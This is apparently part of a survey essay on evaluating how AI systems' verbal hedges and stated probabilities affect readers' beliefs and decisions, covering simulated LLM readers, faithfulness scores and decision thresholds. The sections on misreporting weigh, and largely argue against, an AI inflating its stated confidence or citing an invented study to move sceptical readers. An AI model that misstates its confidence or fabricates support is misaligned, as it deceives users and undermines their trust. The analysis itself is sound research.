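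Finally, the results need a standard of comparison, such as the rational agent benchmark. In the example of the hundred claims with a threshold of 0.8, an ideal agent averages 0 per claim without hedges and 0.25 with graded hedges. If participants who saw the graded hedges averaged 0.10, they gained 40% of the hedges' value. If the best responses to their reported beliefs would have averaged 0.20, they lost 0.05 through inaccurate beliefs and 0.10 by choosing badly given those beliefs. An agent with perfect information would average 0.70, but that would be an unfair standard because the text did not contain that information.

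Few experiments meet these conditions. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 used tasks that had a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 consistently used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis.

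### Applying the test to AI text

The experiments with AI text have some of the same problems. Steyvers and colleagues' choice of questions may have made readers seem more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but on 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader who correctly expected 85% on such questions would therefore have seemed overconfident by 22 percentage points. The difference was 8 points for GPT-3.5 and 1 point for PaLM2, so it explains much less of their readers' overconfidence.

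The discrimination gap is less sensitive to such expectations, because adding the same amount to every belief does not change the order of the beliefs. But the model's internal confidence is not a fair benchmark for people who cannot see it, since even an ideal agent with only the explanations might have an AUC well below 0.75. The gap shows that information in the model did not reach readers, but not how much of that information was in the text.

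Kim and colleagues count agreement with a wrong answer as overreliance, but someone who sensibly follows an AI that is right 90% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Their participants also received a fixed payment, so those who accepted the AI's answer to save time lost no money. The same applies to the hourly pay in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. In the U-Lens study, participants knew how many checks they had, but fixed pay gave them no reason to treat one error as worse than another.

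These limits do not undermine comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment without stated payoffs or priors can show that one group was more accurate than another. Kim and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that first-person hedges raised accuracy in their task, but not the claim that participants who saw no hedges used what they knew irrationally.

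One objection to these requirements is that experiments that tell participants the payoffs and how often the AI is right may tell us little about everyday chatbot users, who are given neither. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers can study such behaviour descriptively, as long as they do not call the decisions bad. They add that leaving the payoffs vague does not make an experiment realistic, because people booking a real flight have goals of their own that participants in a study lack. Researchers could address part of the problem by telling a random half of participants how often the AI is right, then comparing the two halves to see how much of readers' error comes from not knowing this.

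## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a simulated reader, a language model that reads the text and reports a belief as a person would. Band and colleagues paid $0.85 for each human annotation and used 40,000 questions for reinforcement learning. At that rate, one human reading per question would have cost $34,000, and training needs new readings as the writing of the model being trained changes. A simulated reader can also read two versions of a text that differ by one word without remembering the first. Another laboratory using the same model and instructions should get nearly the same beliefs.

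A simulated reader has to give the probability a person would form, even if that probability is wrong. Suppose people take "possible" to mean 0.37, and an AI uses it for claims that are true half the time. A simulated reader that answers 0.50 is more accurate than people are, so the evaluation would miss their misunderstanding. Simulated readers also need to differ from one another as much as people do, because variation between readers adds to the Brier loss and affects how many of them act.

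### Agreement between people and Claude 2

Band and colleagues compared their annotators with each other and with Claude 2, the simulated reader in most of their tests. The confidence columns below show correlations, and the correctness columns show Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Paragraphs from | Confidence: two people | Confidence: person and Claude 2 | Correctness: two people | Correctness: person and Claude 2 |
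|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model, both stages | 0.886 | 0.626 | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| Calibrated model, first stage only | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.842 | 0.748 |
| Factuality-trained model | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

For the fully trained model, the correlation between Claude and a person was 0.626, much lower than the 0.886 between two people. If individuals vary independently around an average belief, a simulated reader that always gave that average would correlate with a single person at √0.886, or 0.94. The result for the first-stage model is less clear, because the figures for two people come from only 5% of the sample, or about 50 paragraphs per model. The 95% interval around the first-stage correlation between two people, 0.719, runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.83, which includes Claude's 0.618.

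The factuality-trained model's correlation of 0.993 is little evidence of how well Claude reads hedges. The evaluation fixed Claude's confidence in plain paragraphs at 1, and a correlation is undefined unless both sets of numbers vary, so it is unclear what the 0.993 measures.

People and Claude disagreed about individual paragraphs but gave each model a similar reader ECE, so their disagreements seem to have largely cancelled out. Claude was therefore a better substitute for human readers when comparing these models than it would be for finding the particular paragraphs that mislead people.

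Band and colleagues' screening of annotators also favours agreement. The qualifying tests used only unambiguous examples, and they later dropped five annotators whose kappa with Claude fell below 0.40, although all five had passed the hour-long test perfectly. They argue that reading isn't a fundamentally hard task, since a text may simply list answers with percentages. That holds for percentages, but readers have to interpret a word such as "likely".

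### Turning phrases into numbers

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compares how people and language models interpret 14 uncertainty phrases. The researchers showed 94 people sentences in which, for example, Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. People could not check these statements, so they had to rely on the wording. Ten language models did the same task.

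Averaged over the phrases, Gemini's mean answer was 4.1 percentage points from the human mean and GPT-4's was 4.6 points away. Individual people's answers were 8.9 points away on average. The weakest model, OLMo 7B, was off by 21.4 points, not much better than the 25 expected from random answers.

Belem and colleagues also calculated how often an answer, in steps of five points, would match a randomly chosen person's. The rate was 25.4% for Gemini and 17.6% for individual people. But a model that always gave the most common human answer would score 27.6%, the highest possible rate, while reproducing none of the differences between people. The models' answers did vary less than people's.

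Full sentences are harder to interpret than stock phrases. Tao and colleagues' final test set contains 1,622 hedged sentences, each with a score averaged from at least three human ratings. GPT-5's estimates of these scores had a typical error of 13.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (a mean squared error of 183). A small network that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings had a typical error of 7.1 points. The network also took about a second to process a set of answers that took GPT-5 over 11 minutes.

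The network might do worse with other readers, because it learned from the same pool of annotators. The filter also kept only ratings near the average for each confidence level, so a program could come close to most of them just by recognising a sentence's level.

Newer models still differ from people on some phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked 11 phrases in the same order as people did, and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People tend to split into one group near zero and another near 50% on this phrase, so a simulated reader that answered 37% would match the human average but few actual readers.

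Instructions can change these readings. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a value of 0.30 for "possible", about 0.20 below the average that the 19 models gave without such guidance. The population matters too. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English phrases but not others, and diverged from them in prompts with gendered roles or Chinese contexts.

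### When "likely" means 0.90 to the writer and 0.60 to the reader

Suppose an AI uses "likely" for claims that are true 90% of the time, but readers take it to mean 0.60. Their expected Brier loss is

0.9 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18

If they had understood the word as 0.90, the loss would have been 0.09. The misunderstanding adds 0.3² = 0.09 per claim, which doubles the loss.

A simulated reader that also took "likely" to mean 0.90 would give a loss of 0.09 and miss this extra loss. This could easily happen if the same model wrote and read the text. In another test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, each model chose a phrase for a given probability and later, in a separate query, turned the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5's number was off by only 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, the error expected from answering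 50 every time. Strong models can recover roughly what they meant by a hedge, even when people would take it differently. Training a model with such a reader would not teach it to replace "likely" with a phrase that people understand as 0.90.

### Simulated readers who know the answer

A simulated reader's own knowledge may also affect how it interprets a hedge. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with trivia statements, half true and half false, and again asked only for the speaker's belief. For the same phrases, the six models that had matched people best gave answers 7.0 points lower on average when the statements were false than when they were true. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. On another 400 statements, taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed significant gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points.

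A simulated reader's outside information can make an uninformative text look useful. Suppose an AI attaches the same "probably" to 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and people believe each one at 0.70. Their Brier loss is 0.21, and their beliefs do not separate true claims from false ones. Now suppose a simulated reader has outside information about which claims are true, and assigns 0.721 to the true ones and 0.651 to the false ones. The average is still 0.70, but the loss falls to 0.18, and every true claim gets a higher probability than every false one. This apparent improvement of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference in loss between uniform and graded hedging in the earlier example of a hundred claims.

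Asking the simulated reader to ignore what it knows may not solve the problem, since the models in this experiment were already told to report someone else's belief. An evaluator can check for the problem by putting true and false claims into otherwise identical sentences, or avoid it by using facts that the simulated reader cannot know.

### Differences between readers

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treats a phrase as a distribution over probabilities, as Yeh and colleagues do. It bases the distributions on a survey of how radiologists interpret phrases in medical reports, then uses them to measure the calibration of 2,662 chest X-ray reports, with matching CT reports taken as the truth. In its version of ECE, a report that says "likely" is split across several bins in proportion to how much of the phrase's distribution falls in each. The method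 also yields suggested changes in wording, such as replacing 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

A wide distribution for a phrase can mean either that each person understands the phrase as a range or that different people have different numbers in mind. Wang and colleagues illustrate "maybe" with a bell-like curve centred on 0.50, the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has a variance of 0.05. If the curve describes differences between people, it adds 0.05 to the expected Brier loss, and about 10% of readers hold a belief above 0.80 and will act if that is the threshold for acting. If everyone has the same vague range in mind and acts on its average of 0.50, there is no extra loss and nobody acts at that threshold. An evaluator needs several answers from each of many people to tell the two cases apart.

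Sampling several answers from a model is not enough to reproduce the variation in people's answers. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), 25 to 30 people judged how likely each of 210 conclusions was, given limited information. Their answers varied widely, and none of the eight reasoning models tested consistently produced a similar distribution.

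Using several different models may not help much either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared passages that models marked in 120 web documents with 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes. On the paper's agreement scale, the median pair of models scored 0.093, and people scored 0.040. The most capable models agreed with each other 4.4 times as much as people did. Marking a passage is different from stating a probability, but the result suggests that a panel of four AI readers, such as the one in *AlphaBet*, could vary less than four people would.

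### Simulating decisions

If an evaluator also wants the simulated reader to choose an action, the reader's choices should at least fit the probabilities it states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models on kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and predictions of social-science experiments. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each of 500 cases per subject, with some prompts asking for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

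Weaker models were more sensitive to how a prompt described the decision. When the prompt called the action a bet, they often acted only at a higher level of belief, even though the payoffs implied the same threshold for acting. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that affects a model's decisions but is missing from its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of a disease, but recommends treatment more often for the group that turns out to have it. Its decisions then reflect information about the patients that the stated probability leaves out. The researchers found such gaps in diagnostic tasks, but they were small for the strongest models.

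Small models can state a probability and then make a decision that contradicts it in the same answer. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), six small models made decisions in 20 subject areas. One task was to decide whether to help a student who may drop out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary help and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so helping was the better choice whenever the probability of dropout exceeded 100/1,100, or about 0.09. When the models didn't reason first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted those probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the evidence was unchanged. An evaluator who uses such a model should therefore ask for its probability before describing any payoffs.

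Reasoning before answering reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. Training on the correct decision rule also helped, especially when the payoffs were described much as they had been in training.

These experiments test whether models act consistently with their own beliefs, not whether they act as people would. If a simulated reader always makes the best choice given its stated belief, the evaluator could calculate that choice from the belief with simple arithmetic. Simulated decisions would be useful if they reproduced what people do differently, such as accepting an answer to save time or searching the internet after reading "I'm not sure". Training a model to make coherent decisions may make it a worse simulation of a person.

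### What validation would justify replacing people

An evaluator could justify using simulated readers by comparing them with people who read the same texts. The evaluator should not show these people the right answers or select them for agreeing with the model. The texts should come from the systems being compared and include plain assertions and verbal hedges as well as percentages.

A high correlation with people's beliefs would not be enough, because a simulated reader whose beliefs were all 0.20 too high could still correlate perfectly. The evaluator also needs the average error for each style of wording, the spread of beliefs and the share of readers above the thresholds that matter. For simulated decisions, the comparison has to include what people choose and how often they check an answer.

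The simulation's errors must be smaller than the difference between the texts being compared. Suppose simulated readers' Brier loss is 0.04 lower with one text than with another. If past comparisons with people show errors of up to 0.01 in such differences, the result probably holds for people too. If the errors reach 0.05, people might do better with the other text.

A simulated reader that passes this test may fail it after it is used to train a writing model, because the writing model can learn phrases that affect the simulated reader but not people. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising large departures from the starting model, and their human study used paragraphs written after training.

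Evaluators can also combine human and simulated readers. Suppose simulated readers have an average loss of 0.18 on 10,000 texts, and people read a random 500 of them. If people's average loss on those 500 is 0.03 higher than the simulated readers', the corrected estimate of people's average loss on all 10,000 is 0.21. Evaluators need fewer human readings when the human and simulated losses correlate more strongly across texts. If the correlation were 0.626, as it was between the confidence judgments of people and Claude 2, the best weighting of the two would need about 39% fewer human readings than a study with people alone to reach the same precision.

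## Is a well-informed reader the same as an honest answer?

Faithfulness metrics compare a text's wording only with the model's own confidence, so unlike reader-based metrics, they don't require knowing the right answers. If a model's confidence is calibrated and readers take its words as intended, a text that reports that confidence accurately also gives readers calibrated beliefs. If either condition fails, the most faithful text may not inform readers best.

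### How to measure faithfulness

Several recent papers use a score that Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) defined in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It divides a response into assertions and gives each one two numbers. To measure confidence, the evaluator asks the model the same question 20 more times and takes the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, judging only from the response. The score is then

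faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the assertions

Suppose, for example, that a response states plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". If none of the 20 new answers contradicts the first assertion and 8 contradict the second, the confidences are 1.0 and 0.6. If the decisiveness is 1.0 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95. Without the hedge, the second assertion would have a decisiveness of 1.0, and the faithfulness would fall to 0.80.

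Since decisiveness is a kind of reader belief, this metric also needs a reader, usually a language model. The choice of model and instructions affects the ratings. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the original method's ratings of short hedged answers correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for its own version. A newer judge reached 0.88 in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

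A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average score by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort responses into ten bins by the model's confidence and give each bin equal weight. They call the resulting score conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that states everything with certainty scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful model scores 1.

### How faithful are current models?

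Most models score close to 0.5 unless asked to express uncertainty, because they rarely hedge. Prompts help somewhat, and training helps more. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and hedged each answer according to how well it agreed with the others. The hedges ranged from "impossible" for agreement of at most 0.1 to "certain" for agreement above 0.9. It then trained the model on these examples, without labels showing which answers were right.

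| Study | Models | cMFG, ordinary request | cMFG, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona, Aharoni and Geva | five GPT and Gemini models | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.70, with a prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 models, averaged over ten datasets | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.62, with simple prompts |
| Eikema and colleagues | three small open models | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.71 to 0.79, after training |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put current leading models' scores at 0.5 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues reached 0.75 on one dataset by telling GPT-4o-mini that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty. Human judges preferred answers written with such prompts in 83% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the answers improved anyone's beliefs.

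These scores are less impressive than they look. A program that added "there is an even chance that this is right" to every answer would have a cMFG of 0.75, higher than nearly every score above, if its confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its decisiveness would always be 0.5, which is 0.25 away from those confidences on average. Yet the hedge would give no information about any particular answer. Yona, Geva and Matias describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, but this is true only of some such models. An evaluator should therefore also report how strongly decisiveness and confidence correlate.

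The trained models do vary their hedges, but sometimes strangely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. It used "impossible" in about a third of its answers to a set of questions about obscure people and works. The model was giving its best guesses with very low confidence, but an ordinary reader would think it was ruling those answers out.

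### Faithful answers that mislead

Suppose a model names the same wrong town every time someone asks where a designer was born. Its measured confidence is 1.0, so a plain assertion is perfectly faithful. A reader who gives that answer a 0.95 probability of being correct has a Brier loss of 0.90. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Eikema and colleagues warn that their trained models can still be confidently wrong and mislead users.

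The retrieval-augmented method of Yeh and colleagues can also start from agreement among repeated answers, but it uses questions with known answers to learn how often answers at each level of agreement are right. Suppose answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time. Eikema and colleagues' method would call such an answer "very likely", while Yeh and colleagues' method would look for a hedge that conveys a probability of 0.70. If readers understand both hedges as intended, the first hedge has a faithfulness of 1 and an expected Brier loss of 0.25, while the second has a faithfulness of 0.80 and an expected loss of 0.21.

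Experiments also show that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can reduce faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried two such methods with GPT-4o-mini on the questions about obscure people and works. The model's faithfulness score (cMFG) fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other. A third method, which rescales a model's probabilities, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 comparisons, so the conflict isn't inevitable. None of these tests measured readers' beliefs.

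### Misreporting that informs

A model can also inform readers well by misstating its confidence. Suppose readers distrust AI and halve the log-odds of any probability it states, which means taking the square root of the odds. If the model believes a claim with probability 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) and says so, these readers will believe it with probability 0.67 (2 to 1). For them to reach 0.80, the model must state a probability of about 0.94 (16 to 1).

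If the model's 0.80 is calibrated, the honest statement adds (0.80 − 0.67)² = 0.018 to the readers' expected Brier loss, and the inflated one adds nothing. If these readers act only when their belief is at least 0.75, they would wrongly hold back after hearing "80%" and rightly act after hearing "94%". The inflated statement therefore does better under a proper scoring rule, but its faithfulness score is only 0.86, while the honest statement's is perfect.

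The argument for inflating stated confidence assumes that readers are wrong to discount it. If claims to which the model assigns a probability of 80% are true only 67% of the time, readers who discount an honest statement to 67% have the right belief, and an inflated statement would make them overconfident. Inflation would also harm readers who already trust AI too much, as many did in the experiments on short answers. To give those readers accurate beliefs, the model would have to understate its confidence.

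### What Faithfulness Divergence measures

Yeh and colleagues propose a reader-based metric called Faithfulness Divergence. It compares the confidence readers perceive in a statement with whether the statement is right. Despite its name, its formula has no term for the model's own confidence.

The metric is meant to measure how much the truth surprises readers, so a lower score is better. It represents readers' beliefs as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average belief is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more closely. Once the truth is known, the evaluator adds 1 to α if the statement was right or to β if it was wrong. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, multiplied by α + β.

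For example, suppose the average belief is 0.80 and α + β is 10. The divergence is 0.12 if the statement is right and 1.80 if it is wrong, so it averages 0.46 if such statements are right 80% of the time. If the average belief were 0.67 instead, the divergence would average only 0.38, so readers score better when they are less sure than they should be. As readers agree more closely, the belief with the best expected score approaches the one with half the true log-odds, which is also the belief the distrustful readers above reach after an honest statement. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the metric isn't a proper scoring rule and say it isn't meant as a training objective.

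The metric also treats a group of readers as if they were one person. If the average belief in a false statement stays at 0.80 but α + β falls from 10 to 1, the divergence halves, from 1.80 to 0.90. Yet about 60% of readers in the second group assign the statement a probability above 0.90. These readers are no less wrong because others disagree with them, and the group's expected Brier loss rises from 0.65 to 0.72.

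Yeh and colleagues' rewriting method reduced Faithfulness Divergence by up to 66%. The test used three small language models as readers, so how well the result applies to people depends on how closely these models match human readers.

### The case for judging the effect on readers

One position is that an evaluator should judge communication by its effect on the audience. The best argument for it is that words mean only what readers take them to mean. The AI that used "likely" for 0.90 misinformed readers who took it to mean 0.60, however consistently it used the word. The standard faithfulness score is partly consistent with this view, since its definition of decisiveness depends on a reader. Readers also care more about the world than about the model. A patient choosing a treatment needs to know how likely the disease is, and the model's confidence matters only as evidence of that.

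Critics can reply that a text may produce an accurate belief by dishonest means. A sceptical reader might accept a true claim only if the AI supports it with an invented study. If the evaluator checks only whether the reader believes the claim, the invented study improves the AI's score.

A defender of reader-based metrics could answer that the reader now has a false belief about the study, and the evaluator should ask about that too. The evaluator could also ask how confident readers think the model is. In the example of the inflated 94%, the result would depend on why readers discount the number. Readers who assume that AIs exaggerate would correctly conclude that the model's confidence was 0.80, so for them the inflated number works like a shared convention. But the statement would have deceived readers who think AIs are sincere but often wrong, because they would conclude that the model's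 confidence was 0.94.

### The case for accuracy about the model

The other position is that a text should be literally accurate about the model's state, because readers differ, learn and compare notes. Suppose half the readers take stated probabilities literally and the others halve the log-odds. If the model believes a claim at 0.80, stating "80%" adds an average of 0.009 to their expected Brier loss, and stating "94%" adds 0.010. But "87%" adds only about 0.006, so differences between readers do not by themselves make the accurate figure the best one to state.

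A stronger argument is that readers learn. If they notice that the model inflates its numbers and halve the log-odds once more, the model has to state 99.6% to leave them at 0.80, and 99.98% to leave them at 0.90. Readers will find such numbers hard to tell apart, and newcomers who take them literally will be badly misled. Tailoring the number to each reader also gives readers reason to distrust the AI if, for example, a trusting doctor and a sceptical colleague discover that it told one "80%" and the other "94%" about the same diagnosis. With honest numbers, each reader can apply their own correction and share what they have learned.

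Readers can learn what an AI's hedges mean only if it uses them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar average confidences, so they did little to distinguish its more confident answers from its less confident ones.

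The models also tended to rank hedges in the same order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. They ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, so models might use hedges more consistently when they reason at length. But someone who learned from trivia what GPT-5 means by "probably" could not safely assume that it means the same in science.

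Yona, Geva and Matias argue for faithfulness on different grounds, that it is achievable. A model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, but it can in principle detect and report its own confidence. They calculate that if a model with a 25% error rate and a typical confidence signal declined to answer whenever it was too unsure, reducing its error rate to 5% would mean giving up 52% of its correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available. However, this supports hedging in general, since hedges trained on readers' beliefs would keep them available too.

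A clearer advantage of faithfulness is that a developer can check it without knowing the truth. A developer can therefore use it on questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether a new drug will work, while a reader-based score has to wait for the outcome. But as Yona, Geva and Matias define faithfulness, "I am confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This doesn't help someone judge the drug unless consistent answers tend to be right.

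A text can sometimes satisfy both positions by reporting the model's confidence and its track record separately. For instance, it could say that the model gives the same answer nearly every time, but that such answers have been right 70% of the time. An AI whose readers distrust it could say "80%" and add that 80% of its past claims at that level were true. If this convinces readers to stop discounting the AI's stated confidence, they will also assign the claim a probability of 80%, without the AI misstating anything. The developer would have to keep such a record for each kind of question, and readers would have to believe it.

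## How far does the verdict depend on the assumed decision?

Suppose an AI makes equal numbers of three kinds of claim, which are true 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Text C marks only the 90% claims as strong, so readers give those a probability of 0.90 and all the others 0.45. Text D marks only the 30% claims as weak, so readers give those a probability of 0.30 and all the others 0.75. Both sets of beliefs are calibrated and have a Brier loss of 0.195.

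The tie disappears once readers have to make decisions. As before, suppose readers gain 1 by acting on a true claim and lose *t*/(1 − *t*) by acting on a false one, where *t* is the action threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, readers of text C act on the strong claims and average 0.167 over all claims, while readers of text D act on nothing and get 0. At a threshold of 0.5, readers of text C average 0.267, while readers of text D act on two-thirds of the claims and average 0.333.

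Text D is better at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, and text C is better at every threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. Below 0.3 and above 0.9 they tie. Their Brier losses are equal because the Brier loss weights all thresholds equally and the two advantages happen to cancel. Text C has the lower log loss, 0.567 against 0.579, because the log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0.75, where C's advantage is largest, than to those near 0.45, where D's advantage is largest.

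### Choices inside a single number

Many common measures have an unstated threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". This amounts to a threshold of zero, where readers lose nothing by acting on everything. Accuracy in accepting true claims and rejecting false ones has a threshold of 0.5, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Text D does better by that measure, with 73% right against 67%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of them, more than half the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, although the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful in practice.

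The way an evaluator counts claims can also decide which text wins, even when the texts and the readers' beliefs stay the same. Suppose the evaluator splits every sentence of the best kind into two claims, which doubles that kind's weight, and leaves the other sentences whole. Text C then wins with a Brier loss of 0.169 against 0.174. If the evaluator splits the worst kind instead, text D wins with 0.199 against 0.204. Counting every claim once also treats a wrong dose and a wrong publication date as equally important.

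The verdict also depends on what readers already know. Readers who can recognise the worst claims unaided learn nothing new from text D, so its value of information for them is zero at every threshold. They can still use text C to separate the best claims from the middling ones, which is worth 0.167 per claim at a threshold of 0.8. For readers who can instead recognise the best claims unaided, only text D is informative.

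All these calculations assume that readers decide about each claim separately. A reader with time to check only a third of the claims has no fixed threshold and wants to check the most doubtful third. With text D, the reader can identify that third, and 70% of the claims checked are false. With text C, the reader has to pick at random from the lower two-thirds, and 55% are false. If the reader instead wanted the most reliable third for a summary, 90% of the claims chosen using text C would be true, compared with only 75% using text D. *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends different measures when readers can select only a limited number of claims than when they decide about each one independently.

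### Quiz questions as stand-ins

Most evaluations in this field use quiz or exam questions because the answers are already known. This assumes that a text that informs readers about quiz answers would also inform them about what they want to know. But how often the AI is right, and how often it can detect that it might be wrong, can differ greatly from one set of questions to another.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, measured this for twelve models from 2024 and 2025. Their score is the average payoff to a user who takes the model's stated confidence at face value, using the payoffs above and thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user who ignores the model scores 0. All twelve models scored above 0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so their confidence was useful there, but all twelve scored below 0 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, where users would have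 done better to ignore them.

The ranking of models also changed. Llama 3.3 beat the smallest Mistral model on MedQA, by 0.57 to 0.47, but lost to it on SimpleQA, by −2.97 to −1.63. Neither result shows which model is better for someone asking about their own medicines. An evaluator could sample questions that people really ask, but would then need to establish the answers, and many everyday questions have no agreed answer. Nothing is at stake in quiz questions either, so the evaluator has to invent any payoffs.

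### Fixing one task

The simplest response is to choose one realistic decision and state it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer earns 0, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The resulting score is easy to interpret, but it applies only to users who find a wrong answer about four times as bad as a right one is good. With a penalty of 1, the systems could rank differently.

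The systems in that test did not know the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests should state the threshold in each question, because without it no model can be best for every threshold unless it is always right. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Even if the threshold is arbitrary, stating it at least gives every model the same target.

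Users could also state the threshold themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a single model to answer or abstain according to an accuracy target in the user's request. Models from earlier attempts failed to distinguish one target from another. Setting the threshold in the request lets the person who bears the consequences choose it, which suits a private conversation. It suits a published text less well, because a text with many readers cannot omit a claim for some of them and keep it for others.

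### Averaging over thresholds

An evaluator who doesn't know the readers' thresholds can assume a distribution of them and average the score over it. *BAS* assumes an even distribution. If a reader gives a claim the probability *s*, the average score is then *s* when the claim is true and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) when it is false. Text C scores 0.304 and text D scores 0.286.

The Brier loss also spreads its thresholds evenly, yet it ties the two texts. The reason is the choice of units mentioned earlier, which turns out to be enough to produce any of the three possible verdicts:

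| What stays the same at every threshold | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Acting on a true claim gains 1 | C ahead by 0.018 |
| The losses from the two mistakes add up to 1 | tie |
| Acting on a false claim costs 1 | D ahead by 0.007 |

The appropriate unit depends on what the readers agree about. *A Consequentialist Critique* gives the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. If untreated disease is a loss of 1 for every patient, and the burden of treatment varies evenly between 0 and 1, the losses from the two mistakes add up to 1 and the Brier average is the right one. If readers instead agree on how much they gain from a correct action, the *BAS* average fits better.

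Extreme thresholds can dominate an average. A reader who gives a false claim a probability of 0.99 scores −3.6 under *BAS*, and thresholds up to 0.9 account for only 1.4 of that loss. The rest comes from decisions in which a mistake loses more than nine times what a correct action gains. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 on SimpleQA and the medium-sized Mistral model scored −1.26, although the two had almost the same expected calibration error and ranked their answers about equally well. Llama scored lower because it was more often nearly certain of a wrong answer. For users who never make decisions with such high thresholds, the gap in scores overstates the difference between the models.

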